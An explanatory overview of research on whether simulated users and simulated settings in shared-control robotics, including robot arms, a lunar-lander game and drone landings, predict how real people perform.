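# Do simulated studies of shared-control users predict real-world performance, and what does this mean for testing AI assistants before release?

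## What simulated studies of shared control replace, and what counts as prediction

In shared control, a person's input and a machine's own decisions together determine what a device does. Many engineers call this "shared autonomy". Examples include powered wheelchairs that steer around obstacles, drones that help their pilots land, and robot arms for people who have little use of their own arms. According to a review of the field, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), the person supplies the intention and keeps the final say, while the machine steadies the motion and avoids obstacles.

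Designers of such a device must decide how much the machine should help and what interface the person should use. Testing every version on people takes a long time, so researchers often compare versions in simulation first. Some replace the person with a simulated user, a program that produces the commands a person might give. Others ask real people to operate a virtual version of the device. Developers of AI assistants now do something similar, using language models (AI systems trained on text that can hold a conversation) to play the customer. All of these methods depend on transfer, the extent to which a result from simulation also holds when real people use the real system.

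### Steering a robot arm with a joystick

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, asked 24 people to grasp objects with a seven-joint Kinova robot arm. Pushing the joystick forward, back or sideways moved the gripper in the same direction, and twisting it raised or lowered the gripper. These are three of a gripper's six movements, and the other three are rotations. A joystick user who needs all six has to keep changing which of them the stick controls. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) describes this mode switching as a physical and mental burden. In a project that *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) recounts, most participants had only one or two independent movements with which to command an arm.

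Collier and colleagues kept to the three straight-line movements and had the computer help with the approach to the object. At every moment it worked out the straight line from the gripper to a point just in front of the object, and mixed that direction with the person's:

a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

Here a_user is the joystick command, a_robot is the computer's command, and α sets the computer's share, from 0 (the person steers alone) to 1 (the computer chooses the direction). If the person pushes straight ahead, the computer steers toward an object 40 degrees to the left, and the two commands are equally strong, an α of 0.5 moves the gripper 20 degrees to the left. The joystick still set the speed until the gripper was very close to its goal, and the arm stopped when the person let go.

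A larger α went with shorter paths to the object but left people feeling less in control. Across the trials, sense-of-control scores and path length were positively correlated (0.52). So the best amount of help depends on whether the goal is a short path or a strong sense of control. Collier and colleagues add that their results do not apply directly to people with disabilities, who are the intended users of such an arm and may experience control differently.

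Those intended users are hard to study in large numbers. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* (2021), a survey of papers from two computing conferences, found that studies with users had a median of 13 participants who were disabled or elderly. A study that divided 13 people among four versions of an interface would have about three for each version. Cost and safety are also reasons to use simulation. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019) built a physics simulator, *Assistive Gym*, for robots that feed, wash and dress people. They point out that a simulated robot can make mistakes without hurting anyone, and that a computer can run thousands of trials in a few hours, on virtual bodies with tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion.

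Researchers still test shared control on simulated users. *Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) tests a method for controlling a robot arm on four of them over 768 trials. Both its "noisy" and "laggy" users head for the target, but the noisy user's commands include random disturbances, and the laggy user has an 80% chance at each step of repeating its previous command. These rules are a neat way to imitate clumsiness or delay, but they are very simple models of a person.

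### Two things a simulation can replace

The user may be a person or a program, and the setting may be real or simulated, which makes four combinations. Military trainers have had names for three of them since the early 1990s (Loper and Sitterle, 2023, *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics*).

| | Real setting | Simulated setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | "Live": a person steers a physical arm | "Virtual": a person steers an arm on a screen |
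| Simulated user | No settled name: a program steers a physical arm | "Constructive": a program steers an arm in software |

The glossary of the US Army's modeling and simulation office, AMSO, lists the empty cell as a defect of the scheme. Loper and Sitterle think technology has since filled it, but their example is an AI that beat an Air Force pilot in a dogfight while flying a simulated F-16. According to the glossary, the boundaries are also loose, because both human participation and the realism of the equipment vary by degree. For example, a person who steers a physical arm while watching it through a webcam falls somewhere between the two columns.

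Moving down a column of the table changes the user and leaves the setting alone. The resulting difference is the user gap. Moving along a row changes the setting and leaves the user alone, and that difference is the setting gap. Many studies jump straight from the bottom right cell to the top left, from a program in software to people with hardware. Write R(user, setting) for the result in a cell. The jump then breaks into two steps:

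R(program, simulated) − R(person, real) = [R(program, simulated) − R(person, simulated)] + [R(person, simulated) − R(person, real)]

The first bracket is the user gap, measured in the simulated setting. The second is the setting gap, measured with real people. The two corner results alone give the sum of these gaps but not the size of each. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 80% of simulated trials and in 60% of trials with people on a real arm. The simulated user may have done 20 points better than people would in the same simulation, with no setting gap. Or it may have done 35 points better, while people would succeed 15 points less often on the simulated arm than on the real one. Both cases call for a better model of the user, and the second also calls for a better simulator. Even a perfect match between the corner results is weak evidence that both gaps are small, because large gaps of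 opposite sign can cancel.

Results from the third cell, people in the simulated setting, show how much of the total difference comes from simulating the users and how much from simulating the setting. Adding the fourth cell, simulated users in the real setting, shows whether the gap between simulated users and people is the same size in both settings. The gap may differ because, for example, a delayed video picture might make a person perform much worse but not affect a program that reads the arm's position directly.

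The same problem arises whenever two things change at once. *SARI* (2022), a study of robot arms that learn from repeated use, started with a simulated operator, then tested non-disabled people using joysticks, and then ran a pilot trial with one disabled adult using a web-based interface. If the pilot's results had differed from those of the earlier trials, nobody could have told whether the person or the interface was responsible.

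### Level, direction and ranking

A simulation may correctly predict the level of performance (say, a 70% success rate), the direction of an effect (whether a change helps or harms), or the ranking of several options from best to worst. Driving-simulator researchers have long made a similar distinction. *Beyond Basics* uses "absolute validity" when measurements in the simulator and on the road show no statistical difference, and "relative validity" when a factor has the same influence in both. For instance, a simulator can correctly show how alcohol affects driving even if drunk drivers' speeds in it are quite different from those on the road. A study with too few drivers can miss a real difference and so wrongly suggest absolute validity.

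All three can give different results in a single experiment. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 14 people steered a simulated robot arm, and 13 of them also steered a physical one. A neural network generated the arm's own movements from camera images and a written instruction. Without human input, the network succeeded in 8.3% of attempts in both settings, so simulation predicted its level exactly. People steering without help succeeded in 44.0% of attempts in simulation and 34.5% on hardware.

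Zhou and colleagues then tried three ways of combining the person's commands with the network's. "Takeover" uses the person's command whenever the person touches the controls. "Blending" gives the two commands equal weight. "Cosine" gives the network more weight the more closely its direction agrees with the person's. Cosine had the highest success rate in simulation (75.0%, against 65.5% for Takeover), but Takeover had the highest on hardware (77.4%, against 67.2% for Cosine). Blending did no better than unaided steering in simulation (44.0% for both), but on hardware it nearly doubled the success rate, from 34.5% to 64.3%.

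The simulator may not explain all of these differences, because the tasks and time limits also differed. The simulated tasks were putting cups on plates and objects in drawers, while the physical ones were stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Blending did little to reduce people's workload in simulation because one task there required long movements directly against the network's, which an even split of control handles badly. The change in which method ranked first is also less certain than it appears from the percentages, since the statistical tests compare each method with unaided steering and not with the other methods.

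### Why a large error can be harmless

A little algebra shows when a ranking survives. Take two versions of an assistant, a and c. Let H_a be the score that version a earns with real people in the real setting, S_a its score in simulation, and b_a the simulator's error for that version. Then

S_a = H_a + b_a

and likewise S_c = H_c + b_c. Subtract the second from the first:

S_a − S_c = (H_a − H_c) + (b_a − b_c)

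Any error that the two versions share drops out. A simulator that flatters both by 30 points still gives the right difference between them. Now suppose a is really the better one, so that H_a − H_c is positive. The simulated difference can turn negative only if the simulator favours c by more than a's real lead. The two versions therefore keep their order whenever

|b_a − b_c| < |H_a − H_c|

that is, whenever the difference between their errors is smaller than the real difference between them. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, simulation overstated Cosine by 7.8 points and understated Takeover by 11.9. Those errors lie 19.7 points apart, against a real difference of 10.2, and they lean towards the option that did worse on hardware. The order flipped. (The "errors" here include the effect of the changed tasks.)

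The condition guarantees the correct order, but the order can also be correct when the condition isn't met. If the simulator overrates the better version relative to the other, it exaggerates the lead but keeps the order, however large the error. Predicting a version's level of performance is much harder, because the error for that version must be close to zero. Predicting the size of an improvement is in between, because the two errors may be large but must be nearly equal.

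One practical difficulty is that a tester knows the simulated scores and not the real ones. The equation can run the other way:

H_a − H_c = (S_a − S_c) − (b_a − b_c)

If the simulated lead is larger than any plausible difference in the errors, the simulated winner is the real winner. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested robot control programs, or policies, from 20 matched starting positions per task in a simulator and in reality. It similarly concluded that a policy that does substantially better in its biased simulator will probably do better in reality. Deciding how large a lead counts as substantial takes at least some real trials.

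### Robot teams in a model building

In *On Transfer from Multiagent to Multi-Robot Systems*, Sklar, Ozgelen and colleagues (2012) sent teams of three small tracked robots through a model building with six rooms and a hallway, then repeated the exercise in a simulator using the same control software. There was no human operator, so the experiment compared only the physical and simulated settings. The robots divided up three or eight places to visit through a kind of auction, with each robot bidding according to its distance. They started either together in one room or spread across several. Each of the four combinations had five physical and five simulated runs.

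| Condition | Physical time (s) | Simulated time (s) | Error (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out, 3 places | 58.6 | 221.1 | 162.5 | 3.8 |
| Spread out, 8 places | 75.3 | 240.2 | 164.8 | 3.2 |
| Together, 3 places | 89.9 | 272.0 | 182.1 | 3.0 |
| Together, 8 places | 168.2 | 457.9 | 289.8 | 2.7 |

(The errors and ratios are calculated from the unrounded times.) The simulated times are about three times as long as the real ones, largely because nobody had calibrated the simulated robots to the speed of the physical ones. But the order of the four conditions is the same in both columns.

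Between the two quickest conditions, the errors differ by only 2.4 seconds and the real times by 16.7, so the condition above holds. It fails for the next pair, where the errors differ by 17.3 seconds and the real times by 14.6, and for the last pair, where the differences are 107.6 and 78.3 seconds. The order still holds because the errors grow along with the real times. Multiplying every real time by three would likewise make all the times wrong without changing their ranking.

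This evidence favors simulation, but it shouldn't be given too much weight. The four conditions are not competing designs, and most people would have guessed that eight places take longer than three. On hardware, the middle two conditions differed by 14.6 seconds, with standard deviations across runs of 17.7 and 15.6 seconds, so five runs of each are hardly enough to establish even their real order.

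Other measurements from the same runs transferred differently. The simulation did not fully preserve the ranking of conditions by average travel speed. Among the teams that started together, the physical robots moved faster with three places to visit than with eight, while the simulated robots moved slower. The same two conditions also switched order on time spent waiting to avoid a collision, and the two conditions with spread-out starts switched order on idle time. The time needed to hand out the tasks was close even in absolute terms, at 0.99 seconds against 1.06 in the quickest case. A simulator can therefore be reliable for some measurements and unreliable for others from the same run.

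### Putting a number on prediction

Later work on robots without human operators has tried to measure how well a simulator predicts real performance. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory, built a virtual copy, and ran nine navigation programs in both. With the simulator settings from a public competition that year, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. The programs had learned to slide along virtual walls and cut corners, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. After Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a second measure, which also rewards short paths, the number of pairs of programs that the simulator ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

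A simulator's results can correlate with real performance even when its predicted success rates are too high or too low. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a simulator, built on a video-generating model, that underestimated how often Google's robot policies would succeed. For the strongest policy, its predictions still had a correlation of 0.86 with real performance across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions.

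*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a physical robot arm, using five policies and deliberately matched tasks. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation (1 for an identical order, 0 for no relation) and a penalty that grows when a simulator reverses two policies that are far apart in reality. The average rank correlations were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. VLA-Arena, which averaged 0.575, reproduced the real order perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions but scored zero when they changed the look of the scene. With only five policies, a single swap between neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.1, so small differences between these scores mean little, but VLA-Arena's range from 0 to 1 is harder to dismiss.

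None of these three works includes a human operator. They concern the setting gap, and the user gap raises its own problems, starting with what to measure. Zhou and colleagues also worked with a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robot arms. On hardware, the assistance cut his task times by 15.5% with no loss of success. He still ranked unaided steering first, and he rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, against 36.7 to 44.2 for the assisted methods. Choosing by speed would have given him the wrong option, even if a simulator had predicted the speed ranking perfectly.

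Anyone who reads a simulated result as a forecast for real users takes some or all of the following for granted.

- The task is the same in both places, including the objects, the time limits and the rules for ending a trial.
- The people in the test, or the people a program imitates, are of the same kind as the eventual users in body, skill and experience.
- Users react to the assistance in the test as they would in real use, including when it gets in their way.
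- The person and the machine perceive as much in the simulated setting as in the real one, and objects move and collide there by the same physics.
- The stakes are the same, so that a person takes as much care with a virtual wheelchair as with one they are sitting in.
- The measure of success is the same, and it reflects what the eventual users want from the device.
- Neither the designers nor an automatic training process has tuned the assistance to quirks of the simulator, such as the walls along which the robots of Kadian and colleagues learned to slide.

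## Simulated pilots in a lunar landing game

For *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) wrote two programs to fly a spacecraft in a video game. These programs resemble the noisy and laggy users in *Robot Trajectron V3*. The researchers tested an assistant on the programs, then on 12 people playing the same game, and then on four people flying a physical drone.

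In the game Lunar Lander, the pilot has to land a craft between two flags. The pilot can steer left, steer right or do neither, with the main engine on or off, giving six possible commands. The game runs at 50 steps a second, and a flight lasts at most 1,000 steps. The assistant receives the craft's position, speed and tilt but not the location of the flags, so it has to infer the destination from the pilot's commands.

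### How the assistant shares control

The assistant learns by trial and error. It loses points for speed and tilt throughout the flight, and at the end it gets a large bonus for landing between the flags or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. A neural network learns from these rewards to estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected to follow it. The network's inputs are the state of the craft and the pilot's current command. If flights in which the pilot steers left tend to earn the bonus on the left, the network learns to assign higher values to leftward actions when it receives that command.

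An assistant that always took the most valuable action could ignore what the pilot was trying to do, and people fly badly when their commands have no visible effect. Reddy and colleagues therefore gave it a rule with three steps:

1. Subtract the value of the worst action from all six values, so that the worst action scores 0. Call the result Q′.
2. Keep every action a for which Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(a*), where a* is the best action.
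3. Of the actions that remain, take the one closest to the pilot's command, counting steering and main engine as one point of agreement each.

The tolerance, α, sets how bad a command may be before the assistant overrides it. At α = 1 every command passes and the pilot flies alone. At α = 0 only the best action passes, although the pilot's command still matters as a clue to the destination. (This is the reverse of the α in the experiment by Collier and colleagues, where 1 gave the computer full control of the direction.)

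Suppose the pilot steers left with the main engine off, which scores 30. Steering left with the engine on scores 45, steering right with it on scores 100, and every other action scores less than 30. With α at 0.6, an action needs at least 40 to pass, so the assistant switches on the engine but keeps the pilot's steering. With α at 0.5, the minimum rises to 50, so the assistant steers right instead. With α at 0.7, the minimum falls to 30, and the pilot's command goes through unchanged.

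### The four pilots

Reddy and colleagues trained a program that knew where the flags were, then corrupted it in two ways. They also added two simpler pilots.

- The idle pilot never presses anything.
- The laggy pilot has an 85% chance at each step of repeating its previous command.
- The noisy pilot has a 30% chance at each step of issuing a random command.
- The sensor pilot fires the side thruster that pushes the craft toward the landing site. It never uses the main engine and makes no allowance for gravity.

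The laggy pilot is meant to represent slow reactions, the noisy pilot mistaken key presses, and the sensor pilot someone willing to point out the destination and leave the flying to the machine. These are analogies, and the pilots' detailed behavior is not very human. At 50 steps a second, the noisy pilot issues about 15 random commands a second, most lasting a fiftieth of a second, whereas a person who hits the wrong key holds it for longer and then notices. The laggy pilot holds a command for 6.7 steps on average, or 0.13 seconds. Its next command then suits the craft's current position perfectly, whereas a person with slow reactions responds to where the craft was a moment ago.

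| Pilot | Success alone | Success with assistant | Crashes alone | Crashes with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 2.6% | – | 15.6% |
| Sensor | 0% | 6.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Laggy | 15.0% | 28.7% | 75.0% | 18.6% |
| Noisy | 15.0% | 24.0% | 70.0% | 16.0% |

The idle pilot's row in effect shows the assistant flying alone. The assistant helped every pilot that was trying to land, though the sensor pilot landed successfully only slightly more often. Even the uncorrupted program landed only 72% of the time.

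### The best setting depends on the pilot

Reddy and colleagues then varied α, after changing the reward to improve the sensor pilot's results. The sensor pilot did best with α at 0, and the laggy and noisy pilots did best at about 0.5. This makes sense because the sensor pilot's commands show where to go but are useless for flying, while most of what the noisy pilot does is right. It is a problem for anyone choosing a setting by simulation, because the best setting depends on which pilot they invent. A team would give the machine full authority if it tested only the sensor pilot, but would let many imperfect commands through if it tested only the other two.

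The choice of pilot also affects which assistant looks best. With the sensor pilot, the assistant trained with that pilot landed 46% of its flights, while those trained with the other three pilots landed between 0% and 10%. With the laggy pilot, the assistant trained with the noisy pilot landed 38%, and the one trained with the laggy pilot itself landed 31%. Each figure comes from only 100 flights, so the difference between 38% and 31% could be chance, but the differences with the sensor pilot are far too large for that.

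### People in the game and at a drone

For the study with 12 people, Reddy and colleagues set α to 0.6, judging by the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player. α dropped to 0 whenever the player pressed nothing. They also strengthened the lander's legs, because the standard game was too hard for people, and fine-tuned the assistant on each player's flights. Each player flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the assistant.

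The assistant helped human participants, as it had helped the simulated pilots. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with it, and both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). The success rates of the two groups can't be compared directly. The paper shows the participants' rates only in a chart, from which Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, put them at between 30% and 80%. That is above the simulated pilots' 24% to 29%, but the human tests used stronger lander legs and personal fine-tuning, which would both raise the score.

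The assistant alone crashed least, people with the assistant crashed more, and people alone crashed most. Simulations with the laggy and noisy pilots gave the same order, although the assistant alone and the assisted pilots differed by at most three points. A designer would most want to check the simulated ranking of different values of α, but it can't be compared with human results because people flew at only one main setting.

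The drone study changed both the setting and the users. Four people, seeing only through the drone's camera, had to land it on a pad with the camera pointing at a chosen object, such as a red chair. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object the person had in mind. Reddy and colleagues trained it first in a very simple simulator, with no wind or sensor errors, and then on each participant's flights. (A later landing assistant for physical drones was trained only on simulated users.) In the drone study, α was 1 when the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the person and the assistant took turns, and the intermediate settings from the game were not used.

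On the drone task, people again succeeded more often and crashed less often with help (p < 0.01 for both), though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal. At most, this result matches the direction of the result in the game. Reddy and colleagues report no scores for simulated pilots on the drone task, so there are no score levels or rankings to compare with people's.

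Participants flying alone issued commands at a steady rate. With the assistant, they first turned the camera toward the object and then left the rest of the flight to the assistant, something like the sensor pilot followed by the idle pilot. None of the four simulated pilots changes how it flies when it has an assistant, so a test with any one of them misses this change in behaviour. The simulated pilot that best represents a person may therefore differ from one assistant to another.

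### One improvement, four different forecasts

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used the same four pilots to test assistance based on "empowerment", a measure of how many different futures a person can bring about from their current position. Calculating it exactly takes too long during a game. Instead, the computer plays out ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measures how widely the lander's final positions vary. The assistant receives a small bonus for this spread:

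reward = original reward + 0.001 × spread

A stable, slow-moving craft can still go in many directions, so the bonus encourages the assistant to keep it steady. If the bonus is too large, the assistant ignores the pilot and hovers.

Du and colleagues compared assistants trained with and without the bonus, first on the simulated pilots and then on 20 people. The version without the bonus closely follows the earlier method.

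| Successful landings | No assistant | Without bonus | With bonus | Change due to bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle pilot | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% | +3.8 |
| Laggy pilot | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% | −1.1 |
| Noisy pilot | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% | +22.2 |
| Sensor pilot | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% | +8.0 |
| 20 people | – | 17% | 33% | +16 |

Results from three of the four simulated pilots correctly predicted that the bonus would help people. Results from the laggy pilot predicted no benefit, or a very slight loss. The predicted improvements ranged from about zero to 22 points, and before the human study there was no principled way to choose among them. They averaged 8 points, half of what people gained.

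Du and colleagues also used the laggy pilot to train both assistants before people flew with them. If they had also relied on it to decide whether to continue, they might have dropped an idea that nearly doubled people's success rate. The simulated and human results aren't perfectly comparable, because both assistants kept learning during the 50 flights that each person made with them, and the simulated figures are for the best assistant found for each pilot.

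### A benchmark without a fixed standard

Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, reused the four pilots but changed the chance of repeating a command to 80% and the chance of a random command to 25%. They wanted to help people while overriding them as rarely as possible. One of their methods sets a fixed limit on the assistant's interventions per flight, and another penalizes it for each one.

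The penalty method beat Reddy and colleagues' method in almost every test, earning more reward for the same rate of intervention. The budget method did about as well as Reddy and colleagues' method with three of the pilots but extremely badly with the laggy pilot, whose flights take so long that the budget runs out. Here too, the evaluation of a design depended on one simulated pilot. Tan and colleagues treat fewer interventions as a reasonable stand-in for a better user experience, but they did not test this with people. They name real human data as a next step.

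Three years later, in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared their own assistant with a version of the penalty method, again using noisy and laggy simulated pilots, and found theirs better. By then the simulated pilots were serving as a benchmark for comparing methods. People also flew with the new assistant, but nobody flew with the penalty method in either study.

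Simulated pilots make an odd benchmark because the same description can produce very different pilots. With an 85% chance of repeating a command, the laggy pilot landed unaided in 15% of flights in Reddy and colleagues' study, 11.9% in Du and colleagues', 61% in McMahan and colleagues', and 40% in *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025). The teams trained different programs to fly the craft before adding the lag. The two older studies also used simple on-off controls, while the two newer ones let the pilot vary the thrust. Scores from one paper are therefore a poor guide to how a method would do in another.

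Sun and colleagues simulated a pilot whose commands contain random errors of varying size, and increased the errors until its success rate fell to about 20%. This makes the task suitably hard, but a simulated pilot can fail as often as a person does while making quite different mistakes. They also tested their assistant with people in a task with a physical robot arm, but not in the lander game.

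### Checking the pilots against people

Schaff and Walter made the most direct attempt to replace these pilots with ones based on human play. They recorded nine people playing a version of the game with variable thrust, and trained a neural network on each person's flights to imitate that person's commands. They compared these imitation pilots with a laggy pilot, which had an 80% chance of repeating its previous command, and a noisy pilot, which had a 50% chance of giving a random one. Without assistance, the laggy pilot landed in 38.9% of flights, the noisy pilot in 19.9%, and the imitation pilots in 0.3%. Schaff and Walter concluded that simple models like the laggy and noisy pilots "do not effectively capture" human-like behaviour.

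That may well be true, but the imitation pilots were not much like people either. Sixteen people later flew with the assistant trained on the imitation pilots and landed successfully 90% of the time on average. With the same assistant, the imitation pilots succeeded in only 0.3% of flights. Anyone relying on these pilots, which were built from human data, would have expected people to fail almost every time. The imitation pilots probably failed because small copying errors carried the craft into situations missing from the recordings, where the network had nothing to imitate. They predicted the effect on crashes much better. The assistant cut their crash rate from 99.6% to 1.5%, and people's crashes also fell substantially.

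In the same experiment, the assistant trained on the noisy pilot had the highest landing rate with all three kinds of simulated pilot, reaching 14.7% even with the imitation pilots. Schaff and Walter gave people the assistant trained on imitation pilots, which was far better at preventing those pilots from crashing. Nobody knows whether people would have landed more often with the assistant trained on the noisy pilot.

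Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) cite this work in *To the Noise and Back* when they warn that a badly chosen simulated user can produce an assistant that doesn't suit real pilots. Their method learns from examples of good flying, so it needs no simulated user for training, but they kept the laggy and noisy simulated pilots for evaluation.

McMahan and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, since the simulated pilots and eight people flew under the same three conditions. In the first, the pilot flew alone. In the second, Yoneda and colleagues' assistant adjusted every command. In the third, the new method let the assistant act only when its action was better than the pilot's for every possible landing site.

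| Successful landings | Alone | Constant help | Selective help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy pilot | 21% | 75% | 83% |
| Laggy pilot | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Eight people | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |

Both simulated pilots predicted the correct order of the three conditions. The noisy pilot also came within nine points of human performance in each condition, whereas the laggy pilot was 47 points too high for unaided flight. This is modest evidence in favour of the old pilots. Unaided flight could be expected to come last in such a hard game, so only the order of the two kinds of help was in doubt.

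The simulated pilots predicted other results less reliably. Selective help beat constant help by 8 points for each simulated pilot, but by 23.5 for people. With constant help, people ran out of time in 13.8% of flights and landed outside the flags in another 14.4%. People crashed less often with constant help (3.6%) than with selective help (8.2%), while the laggy pilot crashed slightly more often with constant help (0.7%) than with selective help (0%). A developer who cared most about avoiding crashes would therefore have chosen the wrong assistant by testing with the laggy pilot.

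This comparison tests the pilots' scores, not their behaviour. None of these lander studies fitted the chances of 85% and 30% to recordings of how long people hold a key or how often they press the wrong one. More recent work has begun to use recordings of real operators, but for other machines. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, built a simulated operator for a robot arm from less than five minutes of real operation. It finds recorded commands similar to the current one and replays a short stretch of what the person did next, with some random variation. Because it reuses real commands, it is less likely than Schaff and Walter's imitation pilots to drift into commands unlike those a person would give.

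The hardest of three simulated assembly tasks was threading a nut. Without help, the simulated operator built from recordings scored 0.16, where 1 is a finished job, while a noisy operator scored 0.24 and a laggy one 0.49. If the recordings are the better guide, the usual noisy and laggy simulated users make unaided control look easier than it is. But Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people behave the same way with an assistant as in the recordings, and the people who flew the drone for Reddy and colleagues behaved differently when they had an assistant.

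## A drone-landing assistant trained only on simulated users

Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, built a simulated pilot that changes how it flies when an assistant interferes. They trained a landing assistant entirely in simulation, using pilots of this kind, and then gave it to 28 people flying a physical drone. The participants landed successfully in 51.4% of attempts on their own and 98.2% with the assistant.

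This study was the second stage of a longer project. In the first, *Learning to Assist Drone Landings* (2020), the team trained an assistant on simpler simulated pilots, and 33 people tried it by using a keyboard to fly a simulated drone in a web browser. A third study, in 2023, used harder missions.

### What the assistant receives and what it does

The physical test used nine platforms, each half a metre square, in a three-by-three grid. Participants stood 11 metres behind the middle platform, where the drone's distance was hard to judge, and floodlights kept them from using its shadow as a guide. Before each landing they learned which platform was the target. The assistant didn't have this information or a map of the platforms, so it had to work out the target from the pilot's commands and its own cameras.

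The assistant has two modules. The first compresses images from two downward-facing cameras, which record colour and distance, into a short list of numbers. Backman and colleagues trained it to use those numbers to reconstruct a map of distances and a map of the places where all four of the drone's legs would fit. The list therefore keeps little beyond the information that matters for landing.

The second module takes this list, along with the drone's position and speed, the pilot's current command and a memory of the last few moments, and proposes a velocity. The drone follows the average of the pilot's command and the assistant's proposal. If the pilot pushes forward at 0.4 metres a second and the assistant proposes 0.2 backward, the drone moves forward at 0.1.

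This module learned by trial and error. It lost points for landing far from the chosen platform, missing a safe spot, coming down too fast or departing from the pilot's commands. During training, a separate network that graded its actions was given the simulated pilot's target platform, information the module never received. When Backman and colleagues withheld the target from the grading network too, the success rate in training ended at only 55%.

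### A new pilot for every landing

Each simulated pilot has four traits, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Conformity (α) is how readily the pilot goes along with the assistant.
- Proficiency (β) is how quickly the pilot corrects a wrong idea of where the platform is.
- Aggressiveness (Ψ) is how sharply the pilot moves the joystick.
- Speed (Φ) is how far the pilot tends to push it.

(In the experiments described earlier, α was a setting of the assistant. Here it describes the pilot.)

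The pilot flies toward an estimated position of the platform, Ĝ, which changes at each step:

Ĝ_new = Ĝ + α · (a_a − a_u) / K_α + β · (G − Ĝ) / K_β

G is the platform's true position, a_a and a_u are the latest commands from the assistant and the user, and the two K's are scaling constants. The last term moves the pilot's estimate toward the true position. If β / K_β is 0.1, an error of 60 cm shrinks to 54 cm after one step and about 21 cm after ten. A pilot with a β of 0 never notices the error without help. The middle term lets the assistant influence the estimate. If the assistant keeps steering further forward than the pilot does, a conforming pilot comes to believe the platform is further forward.

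Three more rules turn the estimate into joystick movements:

J_new = J + (V − J) · P

I_new = I + (a_u − a_a) · (1 − α)

a_u,new = J_new + I_new · I_gain

V is the velocity the pilot wants, which is higher for pilots with a high Φ, and J is the velocity the joystick's current position calls for. P grows with Ψ, so an aggressive pilot gets from J to V in fewer steps. I is a running total of the pilot's disagreement with the assistant, which fades over time, and the constant I_gain sets how strongly it affects the command. A stubborn pilot whom the assistant keeps steering off course pushes back harder and harder, while one with an α of 1 doesn't push back. The four fixed pilots in the lunar landing game didn't react this way.

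After every landing in training, the computer generated a new simulated pilot, choosing each trait independently with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. It also varied the starting height, the route and any pauses along the way. Backman and colleagues don't report fitting these ranges to recordings of people, so the simulated pilots cover a wide spread of behaviour without copying the mix found among real pilots. They later measured the human participants' average commanded speeds, which ranged from 0.09 to 0.44 metres a second when they flew without assistance. That supports varying speed in the simulation, but it doesn't show that an even spread is right.

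### How well each stage predicted the next

The table brings together the first two stages. "Error" is the average distance between the landing point and the centre of the intended platform.

| Pilots and setting | Error alone | Error with assistant | Success alone | Success with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-trait simulated pilots, simulation | 0.67 m | 0.25 m | – | – |
| 33 people, simulation | 1.35 m | 1.02 m | 26.4% | 74.9% |
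| Four-trait simulated pilots, simulation | 0.36 m | 0.05 m | – | 96.4% |
| Four-trait simulated pilots, physical drone | 0.20–0.55 m | 0.08 m | – | 98% |
| 28 people, physical drone | 0.33 m | 0.09 m | 51.4% | 98.2% |

In the first stage, tests with simulated pilots (which had only conformity and proficiency) correctly predicted that the assistant would reduce people's landing error. The predicted reduction was also close, at 0.42 metres against 0.33 for people. But people's error was twice that of the simulated pilots when flying alone, and four times as large with the assistant. The simulation underestimated people's error by 0.68 metres without the assistant and 0.77 metres with it, and these underestimates mostly cancel when one error is subtracted from the other to get the reduction. The prediction was much less accurate in percentage terms, since the assistant removed 63% of the simulated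 pilots' error and only 24% of people's.

The assistant guessed people's goal correctly 79% of the time, and its wrong guesses caused much of their remaining trouble. With its help, people landed safely on some platform in 93.8% of attempts, but on the one they had been asked to reach in only 74.9%.

In the second stage, Backman and colleagues also had the simulated pilots fly the physical drone. This fills the cell that usually stays empty in the table of users and settings, and it separates the two gaps in a different way. With the assistant, moving the simulated pilots from software to the physical drone raised their average error from 0.053 metres to 0.080. Replacing them with people added about another 0.011 metres. Both gaps are small compared with the platform, which is half a metre wide.

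Error in unaided flight also matched well, at 0.362 metres for simulated pilots in simulation and 0.325 for people on the physical drone, but this is partly luck. The simulated average comes from pilots spread evenly across the range of proficiency, with the other three traits fixed at 0.5. On the physical drone, the simulated pilots' error ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 metres depending on proficiency. A group of participants with more experts or more beginners would have changed the human average but not the simulated one. The simulation predicted that the assistant would cut the error by 0.31 metres, and the actual cut was 0.23.

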